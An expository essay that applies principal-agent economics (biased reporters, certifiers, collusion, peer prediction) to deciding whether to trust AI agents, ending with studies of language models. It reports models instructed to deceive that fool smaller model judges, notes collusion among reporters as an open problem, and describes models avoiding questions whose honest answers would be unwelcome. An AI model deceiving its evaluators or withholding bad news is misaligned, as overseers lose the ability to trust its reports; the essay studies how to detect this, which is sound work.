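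The same reasoning applies to a reporter who advises the principal on whether to delegate. Suppose a recruiter gets a commission of 1 whenever the principal delegates, plus a share of her gains and losses. When the recruiter's information is unfavorable, delegating would lose the principal 22.9 on average, so the recruiter will report honestly if its share is above 4.4%. Now suppose the reporter is a cautious colleague who loses 1 whenever the principal delegates, because people blame him for recommending anybody. When his information is favorable, delegating gains her only 2.7, so he needs a share of at least 37% to report it. In this example, a timid reporter needs a much larger stake than an eager one to report honestly.

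Third parties with both the right interests and the right information may be scarce. Haig could judge British intentions because he had dealt with British officials for years, but this had also made him partial to them. A principal has the same problem when the people who know an agent best are the ones who built it or work alongside it.

Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, point out that a neutral reporter can become credible if it suffers when someone exposes a lie. In the example above, a reporter with β = 0 gains 0.05 by calling a weak challenger resolved. If exposure would reduce its payoff by 0.2, it will tell the truth when the chance of exposure is above one in four. They argue that a free press raises this chance for democratic governments. In data on territorial, maritime and river disputes in the Western Hemisphere from 1816 to 2001, they find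 that democracies manage other states' disputes more often and more successfully. Democracies may also differ from other mediators in other ways, which weakens the evidence that exposure is the cause.

### Vouching for two sides at once

Sometimes the principal and the agent each have to trust the other. An agent might hesitate to admit its limitations, for instance, because the principal could promise it a smaller task and then withdraw the offer. Kydd (2006), in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, finds that a reporter biased towards one side can't reassure both in a single encounter.

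An earlier draft, Kydd's *The Honest Broker* (2005), sets out the model. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Trustworthy players would return cooperation and untrustworthy ones would exploit it. The reporter has some information about both players and speaks privately to each about the other. It gains if both cooperate and gets nothing if both defect. The result depends on the reporter's payoff when one player exploits the other.

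Suppose the reporter gains 1 if the principal and the agent both cooperate, and loses e if the agent exploits the principal. Neither will cooperate unless the reporter vouches for the agent, in which case the principal will. Good information makes the reporter 90% sure that the agent will cooperate too, and bad information leaves it only 30% sure. Vouching is then worth 0.9 − 0.1e to the reporter after good information and 0.3 − 0.7e after bad. The reporter is honest in both cases only if e is between 0.43 and 9. A reporter that just wants cooperation has an e of 0 and vouches for every agent. A reporter biased towards the agent does the same, because it likes to see the agent do better than the principal and so has a negative e.

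The principal could still believe a reporter biased towards her, because it would not want the agent to exploit her. But the agent could not believe that reporter's assurances about the principal. This did not matter in the 2003 model, because only the holder had to be persuaded. Building trust requires both sides to believe the reporter, so the reporter has to dislike either side being exploited. Kydd observes that such a reporter is in a sense biased towards both.

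He traces this attitude to a preference for compromise. In a peace negotiation, a reporter that wants a moderate settlement will object if either side breaks the agreement to win outright. The reporter must also not be too averse to war, or it will say whatever delays one, and neither side should believe it.

The prospect of repeated work can keep a reporter with a limited bias careful. In the repeated version of the draft's model, the parties never again hire a reporter that has vouched for someone who then defected. The reporter therefore has future fees to protect, which is enough if it does not gain too much from exploitation now. Kydd contrasts the private judges of medieval trade fairs, who expected many more cases, with President Clinton at Camp David in 2000, who had much to gain from one success and little prospect of another such negotiation. The parties never punish a reporter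 for warning against an agent that would have behaved well, so a principal should expect a reporter with few other rewards to become overcautious.

### What a paid certifier discloses

Many reporters have no view about the agent and sell their reports. A certifier, for example, charges a fee to examine a product or an agent and publishes something about what it finds. *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best to reveal only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard, even though it knows much more.

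The earlier example shows why. Agents' scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each agent wants as much discretion as possible from a principal who grants discretion equal to the score she expects the agent to have. Suppose the certifier measures scores perfectly and publishes them exactly. Its fee then keeps low scorers away, as any cost of disclosure does. If it charges 0.25, only agents with scores above 0.5 pay. The certifier earns 0.125 per agent in the market, and no other fee would earn it more.

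Now suppose the certifier publishes only the names of the agents it has examined, and charges just under 0.5. If every agent pays, certified agents have an average score of 0.5, and the principal can suspect any agent without a certificate of having a score of 0, so no agent refuses. The certifier earns almost 0.5 per agent, four times as much as before. The principal learns nothing, and the agents give the certifier nearly all the value they would have gotten from discretion without it.

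A minimal standard is useful when the principal would otherwise turn everyone away. In the delegation example, a certifier that knew each agent's type and charged for every certificate of alignment would pass all the aligned agents and half the misaligned ones. The principal would then be just willing to delegate to certified agents, so she would gain nothing from the certificates, while the certifier would sell them to 80% of agents instead of only the 60% who are aligned.

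Lizzeri also shows that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure. If a rival offered to publish exact scores for a fee of 0.1, an agent with a score of 0.9 would net 0.8 by switching. As the best agents left, the first certifier's certificate would lose value because its remaining customers would have lower scores on average.

Certifiers often publish less than they know. *Coarse Grades* mentions Underwriters Laboratory, which tests products for safety and typically keeps the exact results confidential. The US government's voluntary Energy Star label shows only that an appliance met a standard, while its mandatory EnergyGuide label gives the energy used. A government agency is not trying to maximise fees, so a coarse label does not prove that the certifier is exploiting its position.

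*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that nobody has a reason to bribe a certifier that reveals nothing. But when producers choose how much to invest in quality, the certifier has to reveal something to give them a reason to invest. Albano and Lizzeri (2001), in *Strategic certification and provision of quality*, find that a certifier then improves buyers' information and the quality of sellers' products, although quality remains lower than it would be if buyers could see it themselves.

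### Outbidding the agent for the reporter's honesty

In 1986 Jean Tirole added a supervisor to the model of principal and agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent and can hide it but not forge it. The agent can reward the supervisor for hiding evidence, which economists call collusion. The reward may be an explicit bribe or an understanding that a lenient supervisor will get favours later.

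The principal can prevent it by paying for damaging evidence. Suppose her trust is worth 4 to the agent, so the agent will spend up to 4 to keep the reporter quiet. Secret payments usually lose some value on the way, because the parties have to disguise them. If each unit the agent spends is worth λ to the reporter, the largest bribe is worth 4λ, and honest reporting pays if the reward w satisfies

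w ≥ 4λ

If λ is 0.5, a reward of 2 is enough. The reporter has bad news about 34% of agents, including 10% of aligned agents, so the reward costs the principal 0.68 on average. Following honest reports is worth 1.8 to her, so her net gain is 1.12. If bribes lost no value, she would have to pay 4 for each piece of bad news, and her net gain would be only 0.44. If, in addition, trust were worth more than about 5.3 to the agent, the reward would cost her more than the reports were worth. Large stakes therefore make it more attractive to obstruct bribes, for example by choosing a reporter the agent has never met, than to outbid them.

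A reward for bad news also tempts a reporter to invent it. Tirole rules this out by assuming that evidence can't be forged. If it can be, the principal has to check it. Suppose she pays 2 per accusation, checks one in five and recognises every fabrication she checks. A reporter that invents an accusation then has an 80% chance of collecting 2, so the fine for a detected fabrication has to be more than 8 to deter it.

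Even partial collusion can make the reports useless if the principal does nothing about it. Suppose misaligned agents in the delegation example win over half of the reporters who would have exposed them. They then get a report of "aligned" 65% of the time instead of 30%, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65, while aligned agents still get one 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 0.9 ÷ 0.65 = 1.38, and the posterior after "aligned" falls from 0.818 to 0.675, below her threshold of 0.75.

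| Share of exposing reporters won over | Misaligned agents called "aligned" | Likelihood ratio of "aligned" | Posterior | Value of delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 3.00 | 0.818 | +2.7 |
| 10% | 37% | 2.43 | 0.785 | +1.4 |
| 21% | 45% | 2.00 | 0.750 | 0 |
| 50% | 65% | 1.38 | 0.675 | −3.0 |
| All | 100% | 0.90 | 0.574 | −7.0 |

The reports stop being useful once agents have 21% of these reporters on their side. Beyond that point, the principal refuses everyone, including aligned agents with honest good reports. If misaligned agents had all of these reporters on their side, a report of "aligned" would count slightly against an agent, because only aligned agents would ever get a bad report.

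Agents would probably not keep paying for reports that she ignores, so bribery might settle near 21%, where she is just willing to delegate and agents are just willing to pay. She would still gain nothing from the reports at that level. Catching a few corrupt reporters would help her only if it brought the rate below 21%. After that, each further reduction would also help.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

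Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly. The rules limited how long an auditor could serve the same plant and allowed the regulator to disqualify dishonest auditors, but plants, auditors and the regulator all told researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Measuring pollution properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

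In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's regulator to test a reform over two years at 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fund also based pay on accuracy. It paid 52,500 rupees per audit to the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat readings, 40,000 to the next quarter and 35,000 to the least accurate quarter.

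To compare the two groups, the researchers also had the colleges repeat readings at plants under the old rules, without telling the auditors to expect it. For suspended particles, an important air pollutant, these auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, which is low enough to comply but not so low that it looks suspicious. Only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range.

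The next table covers all the pollutants measured. The first two rows come from Duflo and colleagues' estimates. The other two follow from those if auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit when repeated | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of violations that auditors reported as compliant | 65% | 14% |
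| Likelihood ratio of a compliant report | 1.5 | 7 |

Under the old rules, auditors passed violations at the same rate as the half-captured reporter passes misaligned agents. The regulator could learn little from a report of compliance, and its officials gave the audits only a formal review. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particle readings in the narrow band below the limit, while 14% of the repeat readings fell in that band.

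Some audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at plants under the new rules. So the reform probably did not succeed merely by attracting more honest auditors. The difference also suggests that auditors had not lied because they were short of money, since the extra income would have helped them audit all their plants properly.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher fees alone would leave a plant free to bribe its auditor. If repeat readings were the only change, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency because plants would still hire them. Random assignment alone would fail if the fee did not cover the cost of the measurements. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution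 at the plants under the new rules rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, but something else could have changed at the same time.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules were also polluting less than the others, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. This pattern fits the regulator's practice of reserving its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. The size of the reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings.

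Lizzeri finds that competition among certifiers can bring full disclosure, but in Gujarat it drove the price of an audit below the cost of an honest one. Lizzeri's certifiers commit to what they will disclose, so a certificate is worth more to a good seller when the certifier is strict. In Gujarat, the law required the report and the regulator could not tell strict auditors from lenient ones, so plants had no reason to pay extra for strictness. A principal who lets agents choose among competing reporters therefore needs a way to check the reporters.

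### Informants who fear retaliation

An agent that can't afford to bribe a third party may be able to threaten them instead. The people who know most about its conduct are often its colleagues or subordinates, whom it can punish for speaking. A successful threat also costs less than a bribe, because the agent never has to carry it out.

Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel conclude that a principal should not respond too strongly to complaints when the agent can retaliate. To see why, suppose an informant knows that the agent is misaligned and would gain 1 by saying so, from a reward or a clear conscience. A misaligned agent loses 6 if it is inspected, as before. The agent sees whether the principal inspects it, but not whether anyone complained. It warns the informant that it will inflict R units of harm after any inspection. The agent itself loses 1 for each unit of harm it inflicts.

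If the principal inspects only after complaints, the informant stays quiet whenever R is above 1. The principal then never inspects, and the agent has nothing to punish. An aligned agent would also draw no complaints, so the principal can't tell from their absence whether the agent is aligned.

Now let her inspect with probability a when nobody complains and with a higher probability b when somebody does. Complaining raises the informant's expected harm by (b − a)R, so the agent needs R to be at least 1/(b − a). But the agent must now carry out its threat after inspections that the informant did nothing to cause, which costs it a/(b − a) on average. Silence saves it 6(b − a). The threat stops being worthwhile when

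a ≥ 6(b − a)²

| Inspection without a complaint | Inspection after a complaint | Harm the agent must threaten | Average cost of carrying it out | What silence saves the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1.00 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 25% | 100% | 1.33 | 0.33 | 4.5 |
| 25% | 45% | 5.00 | 1.25 | 1.2 |

In the first two rows, the agent makes the threat and the informant stays silent. The random inspections in the second row don't get the informant to speak, because a complaint still raises the chance of an inspection so much that a mild threat deters it. In the third row, a complaint adds only 20 percentage points to that chance. The agent would have to threaten severe harm, and it would lose more by carrying out the threat than it would gain from silence, so it makes no threat and the informant speaks.

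To keep informants reporting, the principal can act on only part of what she learns. When she hears the complaint, she knows that the agent is misaligned, but she has to leave it uninspected more than half the time. She will be tempted to inspect it at once, and if informants expect her to do so, they will say nothing. She may therefore need to let a lottery decide which agents to inspect. She can respond more fully in ways that the agent won't notice, such as keeping it away from a sensitive task that it didn't know she was considering it for.

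The example assumes that the agent would carry out its threat even when the inspection might have been random. An agent that deals with many informants has a reason to, because others may not believe its later threats if it doesn't. If an agent expects no further dealings, it may not bother, and an informant who realises this can speak freely. Random checks like those in Gujarat also help where retaliation is a danger, because an inspected agent cannot infer from the check that anybody complained.

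## Comparing several reporters

The Gujarat experiment exposed false audits by comparing them with separate readings. A principal who has no trusted reading of her own can still compare reports with each other, but she then has to ask whether the reporters could have agreed for some reason other than the truth.

### What a second report adds

Suppose the principal in the delegation example consults two reporters, each of whom calls 90% of aligned agents and 30% of misaligned ones "aligned", as before. They examine the agent separately, and it has neither bribed nor threatened them. If both say "aligned", their likelihood ratios multiply to 9, and her odds that the agent is aligned rise from 1.5 to 13.5, a probability of 0.931. If they disagree, the probability falls to 0.391 and she drops the task.

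Now suppose the second reporter copies the first. It says "aligned" whenever the first does, whichever type the agent is, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and her probability stays at 0.818.

| Second reporter | Posterior after two reports of "aligned" | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the first | 0.818 | 1.80 |
| Copies half the time, otherwise independent | 0.868 | 2.79 |
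| Independent | 0.931 | 3.78 |

Reporters can duplicate each other without meaning to. Two honest people who read the same doctored log will make the same mistake.

### Reporters with similar or opposite biases

Suppose two reporters both know the state, a number between 0 and 1, and both want the principal's action to be 0.2 above it. The principal asks them at the same time and acts on the lower answer. If one tells the truth, the other can't raise her action by exaggerating, so both tell the truth.

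This fails if she asks them in turn, because the first reporter can add 0.2, knowing that the second will hear the figure and gladly repeat it. In *A model of expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) found that when two experts speak in sequence, consulting both is never beneficial if their biases point the same way, but always beneficial if their biases are opposed. Full revelation is impossible when each expert makes only one statement, but an extended debate that allows rebuttal can produce it.

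Two reporters with opposite biases can inform the principal better than one. Suppose one wants an action 0.2 above the state and the other wants an action 0.2 below it. The principal can believe the first when it says the state is very low and the second when it says the state is very high. If they report at the same time, the cutoffs for these extreme reports are 0.067 and 0.933, and she chooses 0.5 when neither reports an extreme. Her expected loss is 0.0543, compared with 0.0608 when she hears only one reporter.

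In theory, she could learn the state exactly by threatening to punish any disagreement. Suppose the upward-biased reporter says 0.50 and the other says 0.48. One of them has lied, and she doesn't know which. An action of 0.49 would reward whoever lied. To deter both, she would have to choose 0.1 or less, or 0.88 or more, although both reporters put the state near the middle. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders". It is an equilibrium only because, in the theory, she can believe anything after an event that should never happen. In a 1999 draft on multiple experts, Battaglini argues that no such equilibrium in one dimension is plausible, since none remains an equilibrium if there is even a tiny chance that an expert honestly misreads the state.

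### Asking each reporter about a different question

A principal can learn more from biased reporters when a decision has more than one dimension. Battaglini's example is the 1977 debate on the Clean Air Act in the US House of Representatives. Environmental groups presented evidence on health and almost ignored the economy, while the car industry argued almost entirely about jobs. Both were strongly biased, but legislators still learned a good deal from the two together.

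*Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows how a principal can use reporters with different biases. Suppose she must decide how much access and how much money to give an agent. One reporter always wants the agent to have more access but agrees with her about money. She can trust its advice on money because that advice doesn't affect access, so the reporter gains nothing by misleading her. For advice on access, she can ask a second reporter who always wants the agent to have more money but agrees with her about access.

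The method also works when both reporters want more access and more money than is right, provided they want them in different proportions. Suppose the agent's developer wants access 0.3 and money 0.1 above the right levels, while a vendor wants access 0.1 and money 0.3 above them. The principal asks the developer for access plus three times money, and the vendor for three times access plus money. If the right levels are 0.5 for access and 0.4 for money, the honest answers are 1.7 from the developer and 1.9 from the vendor, and the principal solves the two equations for both levels.

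If the developer adds 0.8 to its answer, her solution gives the agent 0.3 more money but 0.1 less access. The developer cares three times as much about its shortfall in access, so the two changes initially cancel, but the distortion itself adds a further loss, raising the developer's total loss from 0.10 to 0.20. The same calculation holds for biases of any size, because each reporter can only move her decision at right angles to the direction it wants. If the developer and the vendor wanted extra access and money in the same proportion, her two questions would be equivalent and she couldn't solve for both levels.

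Battaglini applies the idea to committees in the US Congress, whose members often have more extreme views than the chamber they advise. In one-dimensional models, such committees are poor sources of information. When policy has several dimensions, an extreme committee can still be informative on questions where its interests align with the chamber's.

### Why limits on the decision matter

Battaglini's construction assumes that the right decision could be anything, including a negative amount. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) considers a policymaker who divides a fixed budget between education, the military and healthcare. A left-wing analyst wants more for education and a right-wing analyst wants more for the military. The policymaker asks the left-wing analyst about the military and the right-wing analyst about education. Their answers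 might add up to more than the budget, in which case she knows that at least one of them is wrong. She still has to choose a division, and her choice could reward a lie.

In this example, she can deter both analysts by threatening to spend everything on healthcare, which neither wants. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that full revelation is possible with biases of any size only if the possible states include a point like this, the least attractive in the direction of both biases. They call such biases similar. If the possible states form a disc, such a point exists only if the biases point in exactly the same direction. When they don't, full revelation is possible only if neither bias is larger than the disc's radius.

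When two analysts differ by only a few dollars, a threat to respond by spending everything on healthcare is hard to believe. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also consider equilibria in which almost identical reports lead to almost the same decision as identical ones. If the possible states form a smooth two-dimensional region and the biases point in different directions, no such equilibrium fully reveals the state, even when the biases are tiny. The reports usually still convey some information unless the biases are exactly opposed. Wolitzky notes that partial revelation is the realistic case with several reporters, and that economists have studied it little.

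These results also offer little help in deciding whether to delegate at all. That decision has one dimension, so if every reporter wants the principal to delegate, she has no second issue on which to seek truthful reports.

### More reporters can mean less evidence

When reporters can withhold evidence but not forge it, adding another reporter does not always bring out more of it, even if the new reporter opposes the existing one. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, show that the effect depends on whether disclosing evidence or concealing it is more costly.

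Suppose a reporter wants the principal to trust the agent. She will put the probability that the agent is aligned at 0.7 if she sees the reporter's evidence and at 0.5 if the reporter stays silent. If the reporter values this increase at 0.2 and counts the effort of preparing the evidence as a loss of 0.15, it discloses. Now add a second reporter with a 50% chance of revealing the agent's type for certain. The first reporter's evidence gives a 0.7 chance that the agent is aligned, so if it stays silent, it expects her belief to average 0.7 when the second reporter reveals the type and to stay at 0.5 otherwise, for an overall average of 0.6. Disclosure is now worth only 0.1, which is less than the loss from preparing the evidence, so the first reporter stays silent.

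Penalties for concealment reverse the effect. If the principal's belief is 0.5 when a reporter stays silent, and the reporter's evidence would lower it to 0.3, hiding the evidence gains the reporter 0.2. That outweighs a penalty of 0.15. When another reporter is likely to reveal the truth, hiding it gains only 0.1, so the reporter discloses. (This example holds the principal's belief after silence fixed, although it would also change in equilibrium.) Kartik and colleagues cite as one such penalty the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

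If neither disclosure nor concealment is costly, each reporter discloses exactly what it would have disclosed alone. If disclosure is costly, adding a reporter can leave the principal worse off overall, even if the new reporter's bias opposes the existing one's. Kartik and colleagues take this as a caution about adversarial legal procedures, where preparing evidence is expensive. A principal who wants several sources of evidence about an agent should lower the cost of disclosure, or raise the cost of concealment, until concealing evidence costs more than disclosing it.

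### Paying reporters to predict one another

Sometimes the principal can't check any report, even later. Peer prediction then scores each reporter by comparing its report with another's.

Paying two reporters when they agree can penalize honest reports. Suppose 90% of agents are aligned. A reporter that finds an agent misaligned knows it may be wrong, and still expects the other reporter to say "aligned" 64% of the time. It therefore expects to earn more by saying "aligned" too.

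A better scheme pays only for information that improves a prediction. It involves a source, whose report earns the score, a target, whose report has to be predicted, and an expert, who makes the prediction. The source's score is

log P(target's report | source's report) − log P(target's report)

In words, it is how much more probable the expert considers the target's actual report after seeing the source's report, on a logarithmic scale.

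With the usual prior of 0.6, reporters say "aligned" 66% of the time. If one reporter says it, the chance that the other does too rises to 79%. A pair of "aligned" reports therefore scores log(0.79 ÷ 0.66), or 0.18 using the natural logarithm. A pair of "misaligned" reports is rarer and scores 0.56, while a mismatch scores −0.49. The table shows the score a source can expect if the target is honest.

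| What the source found | What it reports | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | "Aligned" | 0.041 |
| Aligned | "Misaligned" | −0.268 |
| Misaligned | "Misaligned" | 0.134 |
| Misaligned | "Aligned" | −0.215 |

Honest reporting is the better strategy in both cases and earns 0.073 on average. It is also better when 90% of agents are aligned, if the expert knows this. A reporter that found an agent misaligned would then expect 0.12 from saying so and −0.07 from hiding it.

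The calculation assumes a shared prior: the reporters and the expert agree on how likely each combination of findings is. Suppose the expert thinks 60% of agents are aligned, but the source thinks 90% are. At the scores above, "aligned" is the better report whenever the source thinks the target is more than 61% likely to report "aligned" too. This source puts that chance at 64% even after finding the agent misaligned, so it falsely reports "aligned".

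Reporters might also coordinate on uninformative reports. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a scheme whose score can be the logarithm of the probability of the target's report given the source's report, without subtracting anything. With the figures above, honest reporters would score −0.57 on average. If both always said "aligned", they would each score −0.23 every time, and neither could score higher by being the only one to change their report.

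Subtracting the second term removes this temptation only if the expert notices that the target always says "aligned". An expert who notices gives that report a probability of 1 with or without the source's help, so the source scores 0. An expert who still expects honest reports would award 0.18 every time, more than twice the average for honesty.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) proves that if everyone shares a prior, honest reporting by reporters and experts is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any of them a higher reward. Other equilibria still exist, such as one where reporters always say "aligned" to an alert expert, but those reporters receive no reward. The paper also proves that when priors differ, honest reporting is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough reporters and experts and all their priors are drawn from the same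 population. The priors of a tiny language model and the very large ones it scores may not come from the same population.

### Tests on language models

Qiu and colleagues used the log score to evaluate language models without knowing the correct answers. Several models answer a question. For every pair of models, one as source and the other as target, a separate expert model estimates the probability of the target's answer with and without seeing the source's answer. The algorithm adds the difference between the two log probabilities to the source's total, and repeats this for each expert. The study used 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and models with 135 million to 405 billion parameters. Answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long, so the scores reflect the reasoning more than the final answer.

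Qiu and colleagues told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to deceive. They then compared how well peer prediction and a model judge, which reads an answer and rates its quality, detected the deception. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings predicted honesty worse than random guessing. Peer prediction identified deception better as the size gap widened, including when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert.

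Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A juror who can't work out the answer alone must rely on the witness. A misleading statement therefore damages that juror's predictions much more than those of a juror who can, and it receives a much lower score.

They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The second step restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, and it worked better than training on a 7-billion-parameter judge's ratings.

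The results are weaker for judging whether a particular answer is correct. The table gives the correlation between each method's scores and correctness, for experts and judges of different sizes. These correlations tend to be low because an answer can only be right or wrong, while the scores vary continuously.

| Parameters of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
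| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

A principal with a trustworthy 7-billion-parameter model would do better to use it as a judge, at least for the fairly small participants in this comparison. The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

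Peer prediction can also reward deception when most participants deceive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers outscored honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers usually still scored higher. To check that the method wasn't just measuring resemblance to an honest majority, Qiu and colleagues ran it on equal numbers of honest and deceptive models from three families, and again found that weaker experts did better. But their theorems assume that participants deceive one at a time, and they leave collusion as an open problem.

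Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, use a related method that doesn't require an expert's exact probabilities. They show a language model two responses and ask whether both came from the same source, such as the same document. The score is the share of same-source pairs the model recognises plus the share of different-source pairs it rejects, minus 1. If it recognises 80% of same-source pairs and rejects 70% of different-source pairs, the score is 0.5, while guessing gives 0. The score estimates how much information the responses share. An agent can't increase that information merely by distorting what it knows.

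Robertson and Koyejo measured detection by how often their methods ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair with one faithful and one problematic response. Guessing would score 0.5, and their methods scored between 0.64 and 0.77, depending on the domain. When they altered responses to fool the evaluator, the same-source question still scored between 0.70 and 0.77, while model judges scored between 0.54 and 0.67. The same model can therefore detect problematic responses better when it compares two responses than when it rates their quality. Even at 0.77, though, it would rank nearly a quarter of these comparisons incorrectly.

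### Errors that reporters share

Both methods reward whatever reporters have in common, including shared errors. In the numerical example, two independent and honest reporters earn 0.073 each on average. If one copies the other and the expert knows it, each earns 0.64. They could earn slightly more by ignoring the agent's aims and reporting a trivial feature that half of all agents have, such as a name in the first half of the alphabet. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that their guarantee can fail when agents add shared but unhelpful material to their responses.

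Qiu and colleagues give a reason to expect less trouble from common mistakes. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, so a correct answer may help to predict an incorrect one. This requires an expert who can make the inference and an answer detailed enough to support it. A verdict of "misaligned" alone, for example, doesn't show which mistake led everyone else to say "aligned".

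Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers that pairs of models gave when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the companies had stated no direct relationship between them. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so replacing weak reporters with more accurate ones may make the reporters less independent of each other.

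The same problem appears in more practical tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If errors are equally large and have a correlation of 0.77, averaging three forecasts removes only 15% of the error variance, while averaging three independent forecasts would remove 67%. Averaging any number of forecasts with that correlation could do no better than averaging 1.3 independent ones.

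Taking a majority vote among reporters doesn't solve the problem either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting gave no reliable way to tell which one.

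*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) takes the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong and measures how often both give the same wrong answer. Measuring agreement only when both are wrong wouldn't show how often they fail together, because two models might always make the same mistake on the few questions that both get wrong, yet usually fail on different ones. The paper's figure is more useful to a principal because it falls whenever one model is right where the other is wrong.

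None of these studies asked models to judge an agent's aims, but the delegation example shows how a shared error would affect such judgments. Suppose a fifth of misaligned agents are so convincing that every reporter treats them just like aligned agents. Reporters call the rest "aligned" 15% of the time, independently of one another. Each reporter still calls 30% of misaligned agents "aligned" overall, so a single "aligned" report still has a likelihood ratio of 3.

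| Reports, all "aligned" | Posterior if errors are independent | Posterior if a fifth of misaligned agents fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| 2 | 0.931 | 0.871 |
| 3 | 0.976 | 0.880 |

With the shared error, no number of reports can raise the principal's probability that an agent is aligned above 0.882, because the convincing misaligned agents look exactly like aligned ones. Even unlimited reports would give her an average payoff of 3.6, less than the 3.78 she gets from two independent reporters. To detect the error, she needs to test the reporters on agents whose type she already knows and see what share of the misaligned ones fool every reporter at once. She can't detect it from how often the reporters agree or from each one's separate accuracy. If the share is high, adding a reporter who uses a different kind of evidence will help her more than adding another who uses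 the same kind, even if the first is less accurate.

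## Language models' statements about themselves and their choices

A principal can test an agent's reports about itself as she would test anyone else's, by comparing them with what she can find out. For a language model, that means comparing the preferences it describes with the choices it makes. Several research groups did this in 2026 and mostly found that models choose consistently enough to have preferences worth asking about, but describe those preferences poorly.

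### When a choice is only a statement

To elicit a stated preference, researchers ask a model to rank values or outcomes, or to say how much weight it gives each consideration. To elicit a revealed preference, they need a choice whose consequences the model faces. Without those consequences, picking option A is just another way of stating a preference for A. Experimental economists usually create such consequences with money. If a subject will receive the option she picks, a careless or flattering answer can leave her worse off.

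Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, criticise an earlier study that asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then told them that they controlled a trolley heading for five people. Their objection is that the trolley was hypothetical, so both answers were statements, one more detailed than the other.

The distinction is less sharp for a model whose job is to give answers. When it diagnoses an invented patient, nobody receives treatment, but the diagnosis is the same one it would give for a real patient, provided it behaves the same way in tests and in real work. A principal can treat such answers as samples of the model's work, but they don't show what the model would give up to get what it prefers.

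### Choosing a task and working at it

Wang and colleagues offered 20 models from ten providers pairs of tasks. Each model named its choice on the first line of its response and then had to do that task. In one experiment, the options were two versions of the same job, one with twice as many items as the other. Among jobs with the same output length, models tended to choose the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models.

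In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, and they avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The estimated effect is 310 Elo points, which implies that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise identical one only about 14% of the time. An agent with this tendency that chooses its own tasks could keep bad news from its principal without saying anything false.

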